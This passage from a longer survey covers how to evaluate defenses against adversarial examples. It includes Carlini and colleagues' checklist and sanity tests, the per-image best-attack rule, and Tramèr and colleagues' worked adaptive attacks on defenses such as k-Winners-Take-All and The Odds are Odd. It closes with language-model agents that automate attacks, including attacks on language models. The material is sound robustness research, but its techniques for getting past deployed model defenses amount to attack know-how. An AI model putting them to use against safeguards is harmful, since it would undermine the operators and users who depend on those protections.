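5. A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

None of this should happen if the attacks work properly. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not reveal every case of masking.

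The paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2018, which came with a second talk. Carlini devoted that talk entirely to advice on evaluation. In the slides, Athalye and colleagues name three requirements: a precise threat model, a clear proposal of one specific defense, and a thorough evaluation, which should try and fail to prove the defense wrong. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), a web page he last updated that December, gives the reasons for this advice.

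In February 2019, nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen expanded this material into *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and Carlini has since marked his web page as out of date. Besides Carlini and Athalye, the group included Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and Aleksander Mądry, who had all designed defenses. Carlini had helped break the defenses by Papernot and Goodfellow.

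### A claim that an experiment can refute

Carlini and colleagues begin with the reasons for testing a defense, because those reasons affect how to test it. Some researchers want to stop a real attacker, such as a spammer who cannot see inside the filter. Others want to know how a system behaves in the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it. A third group studies robustness as a measure of progress, because machines can be far less robust than people even at tasks where their ordinary accuracy is higher.

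The researcher has to make a claim that an experiment could contradict. The 2018 paper gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full white-box access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031. The pixel limit lets others tell whether a successful attack changed the image too much, and specifying the access keeps the defender from dismissing the attack by saying that the attacker knew too much.

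*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* avoids terms such as "grey-box", which different papers use in different ways. It recommends listing what the attacker knows: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and either the random values the defense uses or only their distribution. If the weights are secret, the threat model should also state whether the attacker can query the model and what the queries return. According to the paper, any convincing threat model lets the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. The paper also rejects artificial limits on computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is not more robust than one that takes one second.

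The threat model also limits the attacker, so Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under its own threat model in 2018. An attack that uses a different distance measure may be useful research, but it does not count as breaking the defense.

Carlini and colleagues admit that limits on distance match real threats poorly, but they recommend these limits for research because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that passes may still fail under those conditions.

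### An attacker who adapts to the defense

An adaptive attack has to come after the defense is complete. If the researcher then changes the defense, the new version needs a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which researchers save for the end.

Carlini uses a toy cipher to explain why old attacks are not enough. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and anyone can break it by moving the letters back 13 places. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the cipher is no more secure, because the attacker only has to move the letters back 14 places. The designer could keep defeating the previous attack by trying every other rotation and then other substitutions.

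He also argues that stopping existing attacks is no longer an achievement. By 2018, there were more than 200 papers on defenses, and well over half presented a defense that worked as long as the attacker used only existing methods.

In ordinary machine learning, one line of code runs the model on a fixed set of test inputs and reports the accuracy. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 talk, Carlini replaces the test inputs $x$ in that line with $A(x, \text{model})$, the output of an attack $A$ that has access to the model. The test data therefore depend on the model, so nobody can prepare them before the defense exists. The ICML talk also warns that a "hold-out" set is not an adaptive attack. This presumably refers to existing attacks that the researcher set aside while developing the defense and that no one has adapted to it.

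Strong published attacks have the same problem at their default settings, because their inventors tuned those settings on earlier models. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to ask which attacks could defeat the defense, and then show that every plausible candidate fails. They also want researchers to ask why existing attacks might be working badly and how to fix them, for example by using BPDA for a non-differentiable part or averaging for a random one.

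### Self-doubt and released code

Researchers who have put a lot of work into a defense can easily believe that it works, especially after the first attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that you are the easiest person to fool. They ask researchers at this point to try as hard as they can to show that their own defense is ineffective. A programming mistake in an attack makes the defense look better, so researchers have less reason to look for it than in most of machine learning, where mistakes make the results look worse.

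Even careful evaluations can contain mistakes, so Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their full source code and trained models. Conference papers often have only eight pages, too few to specify every detail of a defense, and some researchers lack the computing power to retrain the model. The released model should be the one tested in the paper. It should also come with a one-line script that runs the complete defense on a single input, because developers usually write code to process many images quickly, but an outsider first needs something simple and correct.

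When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner wrote their paper, only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete source code available. They spent five times as long re-implementing the defenses as evaluating the security of their versions, so complete code and models could have saved them up to five sixths of the work. One of the defenses without complete code was stochastic activation pruning, which Carlini rebuilt incorrectly.

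### The three tiers of the checklist

The second half of the guideline is a checklist with 25 main items in three tiers.

| Tier | Main items | Consequence of an error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | 9 | Likely to invalidate the robustness claim | Threat model, adaptive attacks, code, accuracy without an attack, sanity tests |
| Common pitfalls | 9 | May hide a weak defense, if the item applies | Varied attacks, black-box attacks, convergence, comparison with earlier work |
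| Special-case pitfalls | 7 | Matters for fewer evaluations | Proofs, random noise, removing parts of the defense, per-example reporting |

The first tier includes accuracy on unaltered images because a defense that causes many errors on them may not be worth using where attacks are rare. If a defense rejects suspicious inputs, the researcher should show how many ordinary images it rejects at different thresholds. The first tier also includes testing against the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with PGD for $\ell_\infty$ budgets and warn against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone. Its inventors wanted to show that neural networks behave in a largely linear way and never intended it as a strong attack.

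Several items in the second tier concern the choice of attacks. Running many attacks proves little if they are nearly the same, such as PGD and an older version without the random start. Testing only with the attack used in training is also risky, because the model may have learned to defeat that particular attack. For a randomized defense, the researcher should first fix the random values and check that the attack succeeds. If it fails, the attack is faulty. Once it succeeds, the researcher can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

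The second tier also covers comparisons with earlier work. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced this to 80%, new papers should report 80%, because the first result was wrong. According to Carlini, the most common comparison in the literature wrongly treats a new defense that keeps, say, 90% accuracy against old attacks as 80 percentage points better than one that keeps 10% against attacks designed for it. He likened this to claiming that one type of network is better than another because it scores 99% on handwritten digits while the other scores 95% on CIFAR-10.

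The third tier includes an ablation study, which removes parts of a defense to find out which of them stops the attack. Inventors often add components to repair the defense's side effects rather than for security. If the model still resists attack with only these components in place, they are probably interfering with the attack. Researchers should also try a new attack first on a model known to be weak, because it is easy to invent an attack that never works.

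### What the sanity tests detect

The 2019 guideline includes the five warning signs from the 2018 paper as tests, along with a check on the number of attack steps. Each test compares an attack's results with something that must be true if the attack works.

**An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step**, because it can correct its direction on the way. If it does worse, it is probably stuck at a point where every small step weakens the attack, or the code contains an error. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. The attack should make progress at almost every step, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

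**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** Extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker, so if black-box attacks do better, that suggests the defense is masking its gradients. This happened in the inventors' own tests of thermometer encoding.

For attacks that use a substitute model, Carlini and colleagues recommend one as close to the defended model as possible, such as the same network without the defense. They also suggest trying an adversarially trained network. Other black-box attacks send many slightly different inputs to the model and estimate the gradient from the scores it returns. These can fail if the model returns only a label, but the Boundary Attack works with the label alone. It moves along the border between two classes, looking for a point closer to the original image. Black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. In 2019, the ones that did not use gradients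 worked poorly on randomized models, so their failure against a randomized defense is weak evidence that the gradient is sound.

**An attack should succeed more often with a larger budget.** Every image within 0.01 of the original is also within 0.02, so an adversarial example for the smaller budget also counts for the larger. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing examples that it found with a smaller budget. The checklist requires a strict increase, which is impossible once the attack succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a graph of accuracy against budget, which shows the whole range instead of only the budget the researcher chose.

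**An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed.** If it fails, as the original attack on Defense-GAN usually did, the attack is faulty. A large perturbation budget can also make high accuracy impossible. If an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, a model for ten equally common classes is right only 10% of the time. For MNIST, the median $\ell_2$ distance between a digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so no defense can truthfully claim that the median distance to an adversarial example is larger than that.

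An attack without a distance limit should always reach 100% success, so the useful measurement is how far it had to change each image. Suppose such an attack finds adversarial examples for five images at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy is 40% because three of the five images have adversarial examples within that distance. Accuracy is 20% at 0.05 and zero at 0.09. A single run therefore gives the whole graph of accuracy against budget. PGD works with a fixed budget, so the researcher has to run it again for each point on the graph or search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

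**Doubling the number of steps should not change an attack's result.** If the attack fools the model on more images with 200 steps than with 100, it had not finished at 100. For example, seven steps of PGD were too few against the network of Mądry and colleagues, because 20 steps lowered its accuracy further. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 out of 255, Carlini and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 steps to be enough, though they mention a case that required a million. Almost any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. More steps will not help an attack that has finished at a poor stopping point, so Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

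**Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** If it does, the gradient attack needs repair, because it uses the gradient to choose its changes and should do better than random guessing. The guideline recommends trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. The researcher starts with large changes and, after each success, tries only smaller ones.

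The rounding defense from the worked example of BPDA shows why one or two of these tests are not enough. The input is 0.43, the defense rounds it to 0.4, and the label changes once the input passes 0.45. A gradient attack that starts at 0.43 with a budget of 0.03 never moves, because the rounding makes its gradient zero.

| Test | Result | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps against one | Both attacks stay at 0.43 | No |
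| Twice as many steps | The attack stays at 0.43 | No |
| White-box against black-box | An attack computed without the rounding reaches 0.46 and changes the label, but the white-box attack fails | Yes |
| Larger budget | The attack still never succeeds | Yes |
| No limit | The attack still never succeeds | Yes |
| Random search | One in six random inputs between 0.40 and 0.46 changes the label | Yes |

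The first two tests compare the gradient attack with another version of itself. Both versions fail for the same reason, so comparing them doesn't reveal the failure. The other four compare it with an attack that does not depend on the missing gradient, or with a result that must hold for any model.

### The best attack for each image

A researcher who has run several attacks still has to combine the results. Athalye and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2018, and the guideline adopts it. For each image, take the result of whichever attack worked best, and only then average over the images. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. For a set of images $X$ and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, the researcher should report

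$$\underset{x \in X}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a(x)) \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \underset{x \in X}{\mathrm{mean}} \; f(a(x)).$$

The second expression averages over the images first, then picks the attack with the lowest average. Suppose attack A fools the model on images 1 and 2, while attack B fools it on images 3 and 4.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
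|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but succeed on different images, a paper that reported only the better attack would give 50%. But someone with access to the model can try both attacks on every image and keep whichever works, which leaves 0%. Accuracy measured this way is never higher than accuracy under the best single attack, so it gives a tighter upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often very close in practice.

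The rule also prevents the common confusion that arises when one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y. If both defenses have the same threat model and face the same set of attacks, each gets a single number. Runs of one attack from different starting points can also count as separate attacks. In *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, the user runs PGD several times from random starting points and keeps the strongest adversarial example for each image.

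Under the rule, an attack on a randomized defense can count as successful through luck, because a model that errs at random will misclassify almost any image if the attacker tries often enough. Athalye and colleagues guarded against this in 2018 by requiring the model to be wrong in all ten random draws.

### The warning against following the list

Carlini and colleagues call the checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and their first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly.

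"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" calls its checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. The network of Mądry and colleagues was among the strongest defenses of the time, yet its evaluation did not satisfy every item. The paper also predicts that some completely ineffective defenses would probably satisfy them all, because it includes an item only if that item would have exposed several known faulty evaluations. The list therefore covers mistakes that people had already made and noticed, but a new kind of defense can fail in a new way. For example, a checklist from 2017 could not have recommended BPDA, which did not exist yet.

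The warning is hard to reconcile with the first tier, where Carlini and colleagues say an error probably means that an evaluation has "fundamental and irredeemable flaws". The items in that tier also differ in importance. A paper without a threat model makes no claim that can be tested, while a missing installation guide makes the claim harder to check, though it may still be true. Carlini and colleagues add only that researchers who deviate on purpose may wish to explain why, so readers and reviewers must judge which omissions matter.

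Carlini and colleagues would want outsiders to repeat the evaluations even if every researcher followed every recommendation. They counted about one paper that re-examined earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Whether the document stayed alive

Carlini and colleagues called the guideline a living document. They expected other mistakes to replace the ones common in 2019, promised to update the checklist periodically, and put the source text in a public GitHub repository where anyone could suggest changes.

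The paper's latest preprint version dates from 20 February 2019, two days after the first. In June 2025, the repository's changelog still had only two entries, one for the initial release and one for a note explaining the author order. Both entries mistakenly give the year as 2018.

However, the text in the repository has changed more than the changelog suggests. The preprint lists convergence only in the second tier. The repository version also puts it in the first, together with a new check that the attack has used enough random starting points. The newer text recommends checking the loss as well as the success rate when doubling the number of steps, because the loss can keep improving after the success rate levels off. It also adds an exception to the advice on computing power. A defense might be of interest if it could guarantee that every attack needs enormous computation, such as $2^{30}$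 gradient evaluations.

The changelog does not date these changes. The script that builds a new PDF after each change uses GitHub Actions, which GitHub opened to all users in November 2019, so someone was probably still maintaining the repository around then or later. But the checklist and recommendations still name no attack from after early 2019. The maintainers improved the existing tests but did not add the new kinds of mistakes they had expected to find. The preprint does not include the improvements either.

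Newer advice has appeared in separate papers instead. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues including Carlini, covers automated checks for faulty attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, also examines how far to trust robustness tests.

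## How to find an attack for a particular defense

The 2019 guideline requires an adaptive attack but does not explain how to devise one. Earlier papers on broken defenses were little help, because they usually described only the attack that finally worked. By 2020, most researchers tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses but still chose weak ones. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry suspected that these incomplete accounts were one reason, so they wrote *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* as a tutorial. It covers thirteen defenses accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen.

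Each case study begins by explaining the defense, and Tramèr and colleagues encourage readers to pause there and think of their own attack. It then describes the researchers' first suspicions, experiments (including some that failed) and final attack in the order they happened, followed by lessons and a few exercises. The researchers chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one they chose. This variety suits a tutorial, but the thirteen defenses are not a random sample of published ones.

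### From reading the paper to running the attack

The method has six steps:

1. Read the paper, looking for reasons why the defense might still be vulnerable.
2. Read the source code, which may differ from the description.
3. Form hypotheses about why the original attacks failed, and test them with small experiments.
4. Choose a loss that gradient descent could plausibly optimize.
5. Choose an optimizer, meaning the procedure that searches for an image with a high loss.
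6. Run the attack, find out what went wrong, and return to an earlier step.

One of the thirteen defenses combines many small networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into a grey square. This result suggested masked gradients. The likely cause was in the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and took another when computing the loss. These steps made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed them and used a different loss. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell below 20%, compared with the claimed 57%. When they aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five starting points each, accuracy fell below 5%.

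*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows the same order of work, starting from the moment Carlini first opened a defense's code. The defense was a detector, and he measured the probability that it rates an adversarial example as more suspicious than an ordinary image, where 0.5 is chance. He spent the first 26 minutes on setup, then wrote a plain PGD attack and checked that it reproduced the published results. He explains that he could not have trusted his later results without this check. He began on a stronger attack after 59 minutes, and 13 minutes later the detector's score was 0.40. It was 0.017 by the end, after nearly two and a half hours.

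### Seven themes and the case for simplicity

Tramèr and colleagues found seven themes that recurred across their attacks and numbered them T0 to T6.

| Theme | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Start with plain gradient descent and add a component only if the simpler attack fails | A search along a straight line replaced a loss with four terms |
| T1 | Attack the whole defense, including any step that processes the image first | Once the attack included a compression step, fooling the network took 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as the 15 for an undefended one |
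| T2 | Find the components that decide the outcome and attack only those | In a classifier that added up four terms, only one differed much between classes |
| T3 | Choose a goal that is easier to optimize | Aim at one particular wrong label, or imitate another image |
| T4 | Use a consistent loss, whose higher values mean a better attack | The attack on a group of detectors, described below |
| T5 | Try different optimizers, with enough steps and restarts | The attack on Ensemble Diversity, described below |
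| T6 | If the defense includes adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack | Training against a weak attack left 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gives over 40% |

T1 and T2 can conflict, because T1 favors including every part of the defense in the attack and T2 favors leaving some parts out. Tramèr and colleagues give no fixed rule for choosing between them, but they treat most of the themes as ways to simplify an attack.

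Their attack on a detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength shows why they value simplicity. The detector accepts an image only if it passes two tests. Random noise must not change the prediction much, and a standard attack must be able to change it within a few steps. Ordinary images usually pass both. The original evaluation used a loss with four terms, one for fooling the classifier and three for passing the tests. If such an attack fails, the fault could lie in any of the terms or in the balance between them.

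Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make an image that the network misclassified with high confidence. That image passed the detector's noise test but failed its second test because it was too hard to change back. They then used binary search along the line between this image and the original to find a point that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial examples.

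Carlini still gives this advice. In an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that the simplest objective is usually the best because it is easy to debug and gets an attacker about 90% of the way. He gave the example of PGD, which limits the size of the change and tries only to fool the model. His own earlier attack tried to fool the model and keep the change small at the same time. He considers PGD almost as effective and much simpler.

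### A loss that rewards the right thing

Attacks can fail because the loss is hard to optimize, as with masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, in which the loss does not measure whether the attack succeeds. Even a perfect optimizer might then return an image that the model classifies correctly. They call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

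The clearest example comes from a defense with one detector per class, each trained to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to adversarial examples from the others. If $h_i(x)$ is the score from detector $i$, the defense picks the class with the highest score and rejects the image if even that score is low. Its inventors attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong classes:

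$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \ne y} h_i(x').$$

This loss ignores the score of the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues instead pick a target class $t$ and maximize its lead over the highest-scoring other class, $h_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x')$. The table compares the two losses on invented scores for three classes, where A is the correct class and B is the target.

| Image | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Label | Original loss | Lead of B |
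|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 2 | 1 | A | 2 | −3 |
| All scores 4 higher | 9 | 6 | 5 | A | 6 | −3 |
| B slightly ahead | 4 | 4.5 | 1 | B | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The original loss is highest for the second image, so an optimizer would select that image, which doesn't fool the classifier, over the third, which does. B's lead is largest for the third image. Once the target class leads by a small margin, the new attack raises the target's own score so that the defense does not reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack with each wrong class as the target and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

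They stopped there, although 37% accuracy is far from zero, because the defense was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, the attack was simple too, and doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. An unlimited attack that maximized one detector's score also produced pictures that looked like that detector's class, as happens with other robust models. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) gives a similar property as perhaps the most convincing reason to hope that a later defense would be different. But Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of this kind is not proof.

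Tramèr and colleagues once broke their own rule about using a consistent loss. EMPIR classifies inputs by majority vote among three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, because it was the simplest loss they could think of. They knew it was inconsistent with a majority vote, but the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

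### k-Winners-Take-All: when the gradient is useless

In most image classifiers, each layer sets negative outputs to zero and passes on the rest. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the $k$ largest outputs of a layer, a tenth of them in the version under attack, and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are among the largest, which makes the network's predictions jump. The inventors intended these jumps to make gradients useless. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 when they combined the defense with adversarial training, and 13.1% when they used it alone.

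The defense's designers had tested it using gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. They had also tried adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because such examples typically succeed less than half the time and are therefore unlikely to disprove a claim of 50% accuracy under attack.

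The first attack ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the network's scores along a random direction away from an image then showed flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, even though the largest change was only 0.1%. A gradient describes only the slope of the stretch where the image lies, not the jumps. This led to the hypothesis that an attack should compare the loss at points farther apart.

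This is the method of finite differences. In a common form, the attacker draws random changes $\delta_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, measures the loss on both sides of the image, and computes

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j \big[L(x + \delta_j, y) - L(x - \delta_j, y)\big].$$

A change that raises the loss more than its opposite does pulls the estimate in its own direction. The rounding defense from the worked example of BPDA shows why this helps. The input is 0.43, and the gradient is zero at 0.40 and at 0.46, so averaging gradients would give zero again. But the score for class B is 0.27 at 0.40 and 0.73 at 0.46. Dividing the difference by the distance gives a slope of about 7.7, which tells the attacker to increase the input. (The formula in the longer version of the paper averages gradients, but this is presumably a misprint, since the text of both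 versions describes finite differences.)

Tramèr and colleagues tried 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, which took about two million runs of the network per image. The defended network's accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training and from 13.1% to 0% without it. A similar network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had removed most of the protection. The masked gradients had presumably weakened the attack used in training, as happened with thermometer encoding in 2018.

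### The Odds are Odd: when a detector looks for odd scores

The Odds are Odd is a detector based on the idea that noise affects adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Let $z(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$, and let $y$ be the class it predicts. The lead of $y$ over another class is $m_i(x) = z(x)_y - z(x)_i$. The detector adds random noise $\delta$ many times and measures how much the lead shrinks on average:

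$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m_i(x + \delta)\big].$$

The detector rejects an image if the predicted class's lead over any other class shrinks by more than a set threshold. Its inventors claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They had tested it with standard attacks and with PGD combined with EOT.

Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious warning signs in these results, so they examined the two parts of the formula separately. To see how different attacks fail, suppose the detector rejects an image if its lead shrinks by more than 3.

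| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |
| From PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| From PGD with EOT | 30 | 25 | 5 | Yes |
| From an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 | Yes |

PGD makes the classifier far more confident than it is about ordinary images, so the top class's lead over the others can shrink a lot. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the border between two classes, where noise easily pushes the image back. Averaging with EOT makes the image more resistant to noise but leaves the confidence abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example should roughly match an ordinary image in both the classifier's confidence and resistance to noise.

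To get one, they imitated an ordinary image. They chose an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the scores of the altered image match its scores:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2.$$

The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial examples. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught just 10%, because it had to be more lenient with each kind to avoid raising more false alarms. The attack still did not control how the scores behaved under noise, so Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the matching loss. The detector then caught none. The conference version of their paper reports 17% and 0% as the defense's accuracy, which is equivalent if catching an adversarial example counts as a correct answer. EOT had failed for the defense's inventors because they combined it with the wrong goal.

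Matching can also target an inner layer instead of the final scores. If that layer's values are nearly the same as for a real image of another class, everything the defense computes from them will be nearly the same too, including any test for adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues used this against a complicated classifier whose CIFAR-10 version took its input from an inner layer of an existing network. They had reached 99% success with a more elaborate attack before they noticed that they could match that layer directly, which worked every time. However, matching is hard against adversarially trained networks, and they left how well the detector would work with one as an exercise.

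### Ensemble Diversity: when the attack stops too early

Ensemble Diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for assigning different probabilities to the incorrect classes. An adversarial example that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this design that would mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. But the original paper had tested many attacks and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

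Three of those attacks were nearly the same method. Two results also looked odd. The defense had scored higher than one of the best adversarially trained networks at a budget of 0.02, and PGD had done worse than an older attack that differs only in starting at the original image instead of a random point.

All three similar attacks had taken ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. With these settings, an attack that starts at the original image can reach a pixel's limit only if every step moves that pixel in the same direction. PGD may start with a pixel near the wrong limit, and could then need up to twenty steps to reach the right one, which may explain why it did worse. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had not finished, so they kept the inventors' code and changed the settings one after another.

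| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The other attack, by Brendel and others, follows the border between classes, as the Boundary Attack does. It did not exist when the inventors first published their defense, but PGD did, and better settings for PGD account for the fall from 48% to 7%. PGD uses hardly any knowledge of how the defense works. It is adaptive here only in that Tramèr and colleagues tuned it to this particular model.

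### Known tools in the wrong place

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had to invent BPDA to break some of the ICLR defenses. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They concluded that researchers already had the tools but used them badly, for example by running an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

Small differences in an attack's procedure could greatly change the measured accuracy. The defense Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. Its inventors attacked it by running PGD several times and averaging the finished adversarial examples, which left about 57% accuracy. But averaging the results of several failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every PGD step, which made each step's direction more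 reliable. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) was disappointed to have learned no deep new lesson from the thirteen defenses. He wrote that they failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, often by making gradient descent difficult. That description fits k-Winners-Take-All, but the case studies are more varied than it suggests. Ensemble Diversity's gradients worked well enough once the attack took larger steps, and the original evaluation of the group of detectors optimized the wrong quantity.

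Carlini's experience also makes it easier for him to find the weak point. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, he said he compares each new image defense with a long list of those he has broken and looks for the pattern it fits. Impossible results are another clue. For example, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense called Sabre, which had a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where no model can exceed 10%. In another test, its reported accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack, so an attack that left every image unchanged would have been stronger. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%. The original line used BPDA where it did not belong.

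### Whether a program could do this

Tramèr and colleagues write that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". They argue that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They also note that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, only partly succeeded against two defenses that their own attacks broke completely. But a few months later, Carlini called breaking defenses "often a purely mechanical process" that takes little deep thought.

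The argument shows that no fixed list of attacks can be enough. It does not rule out a program that examines the defense before choosing an attack, as a human attacker does. Such a program would also have the advantage of going second, which Carlini said in the interview that attackers have. He would find it hard to write one attack that works against every possible defense, but he only has to beat the one he is attacking.

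*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao et al., 2021) describes a program that searches for an attack on a given defense by combining parts of earlier attacks. The program first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by removing layers or applying BPDA. It then tries different attacks, losses and settings on a small sample of images, keeps the most promising combinations, and tests those on more images. It repeats the search on the images for which it has not yet found an adversarial example. It always checks the results against the unmodified defense. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found adversarial examples for an additional 3% to 51% of the images compared with AutoAttack.

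Yao and colleagues also compared their program with attacks designed by hand. For k-Winners-Take-All, they removed finite differences from the program's toolkit to see whether it could find an attack without them. The program reduced the defense's accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. It reduced the accuracy of Turning a Weakness into a Strength to 3.07%, compared with 0% for the attack designed by hand. It reduced a third defense's accuracy to 26.87%, lower than the 31.6% that the defense's inventors had achieved with their own adaptive attack. These results suggest that much of the work of finding an attack is choosing and tuning known parts. But people had invented all the parts, and Yao and colleagues expected that experts would still have to design new kinds of attack.

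Language models can also write the code for an attack, which makes them less dependent on a fixed set of parts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 51 implementations of defenses from real research code and divided the task into four steps. The best model on this code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 defenses to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and carried out successful one-step attacks on 13 and successful many-step attacks on 11. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. Many failures were ordinary programming problems. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow. But when a gradient existed and did not lead to adversarial examples, the model never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues would form a new hypothesis at this step.

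The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), published a few months later, reported that several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of a second set, which researchers had rewritten as simple exercises. That year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still described the best approach to most image defenses as a person writing some code and running it. In *Claudini* (2026), however, agents based on language models invented new attack algorithms by repeatedly proposing, testing and improving a method. The results outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models. Those experiments contradict the general claim that people must design every adaptive attack by hand, although they did not involve image defenses.

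## Automated attacks and tests for faulty evaluations

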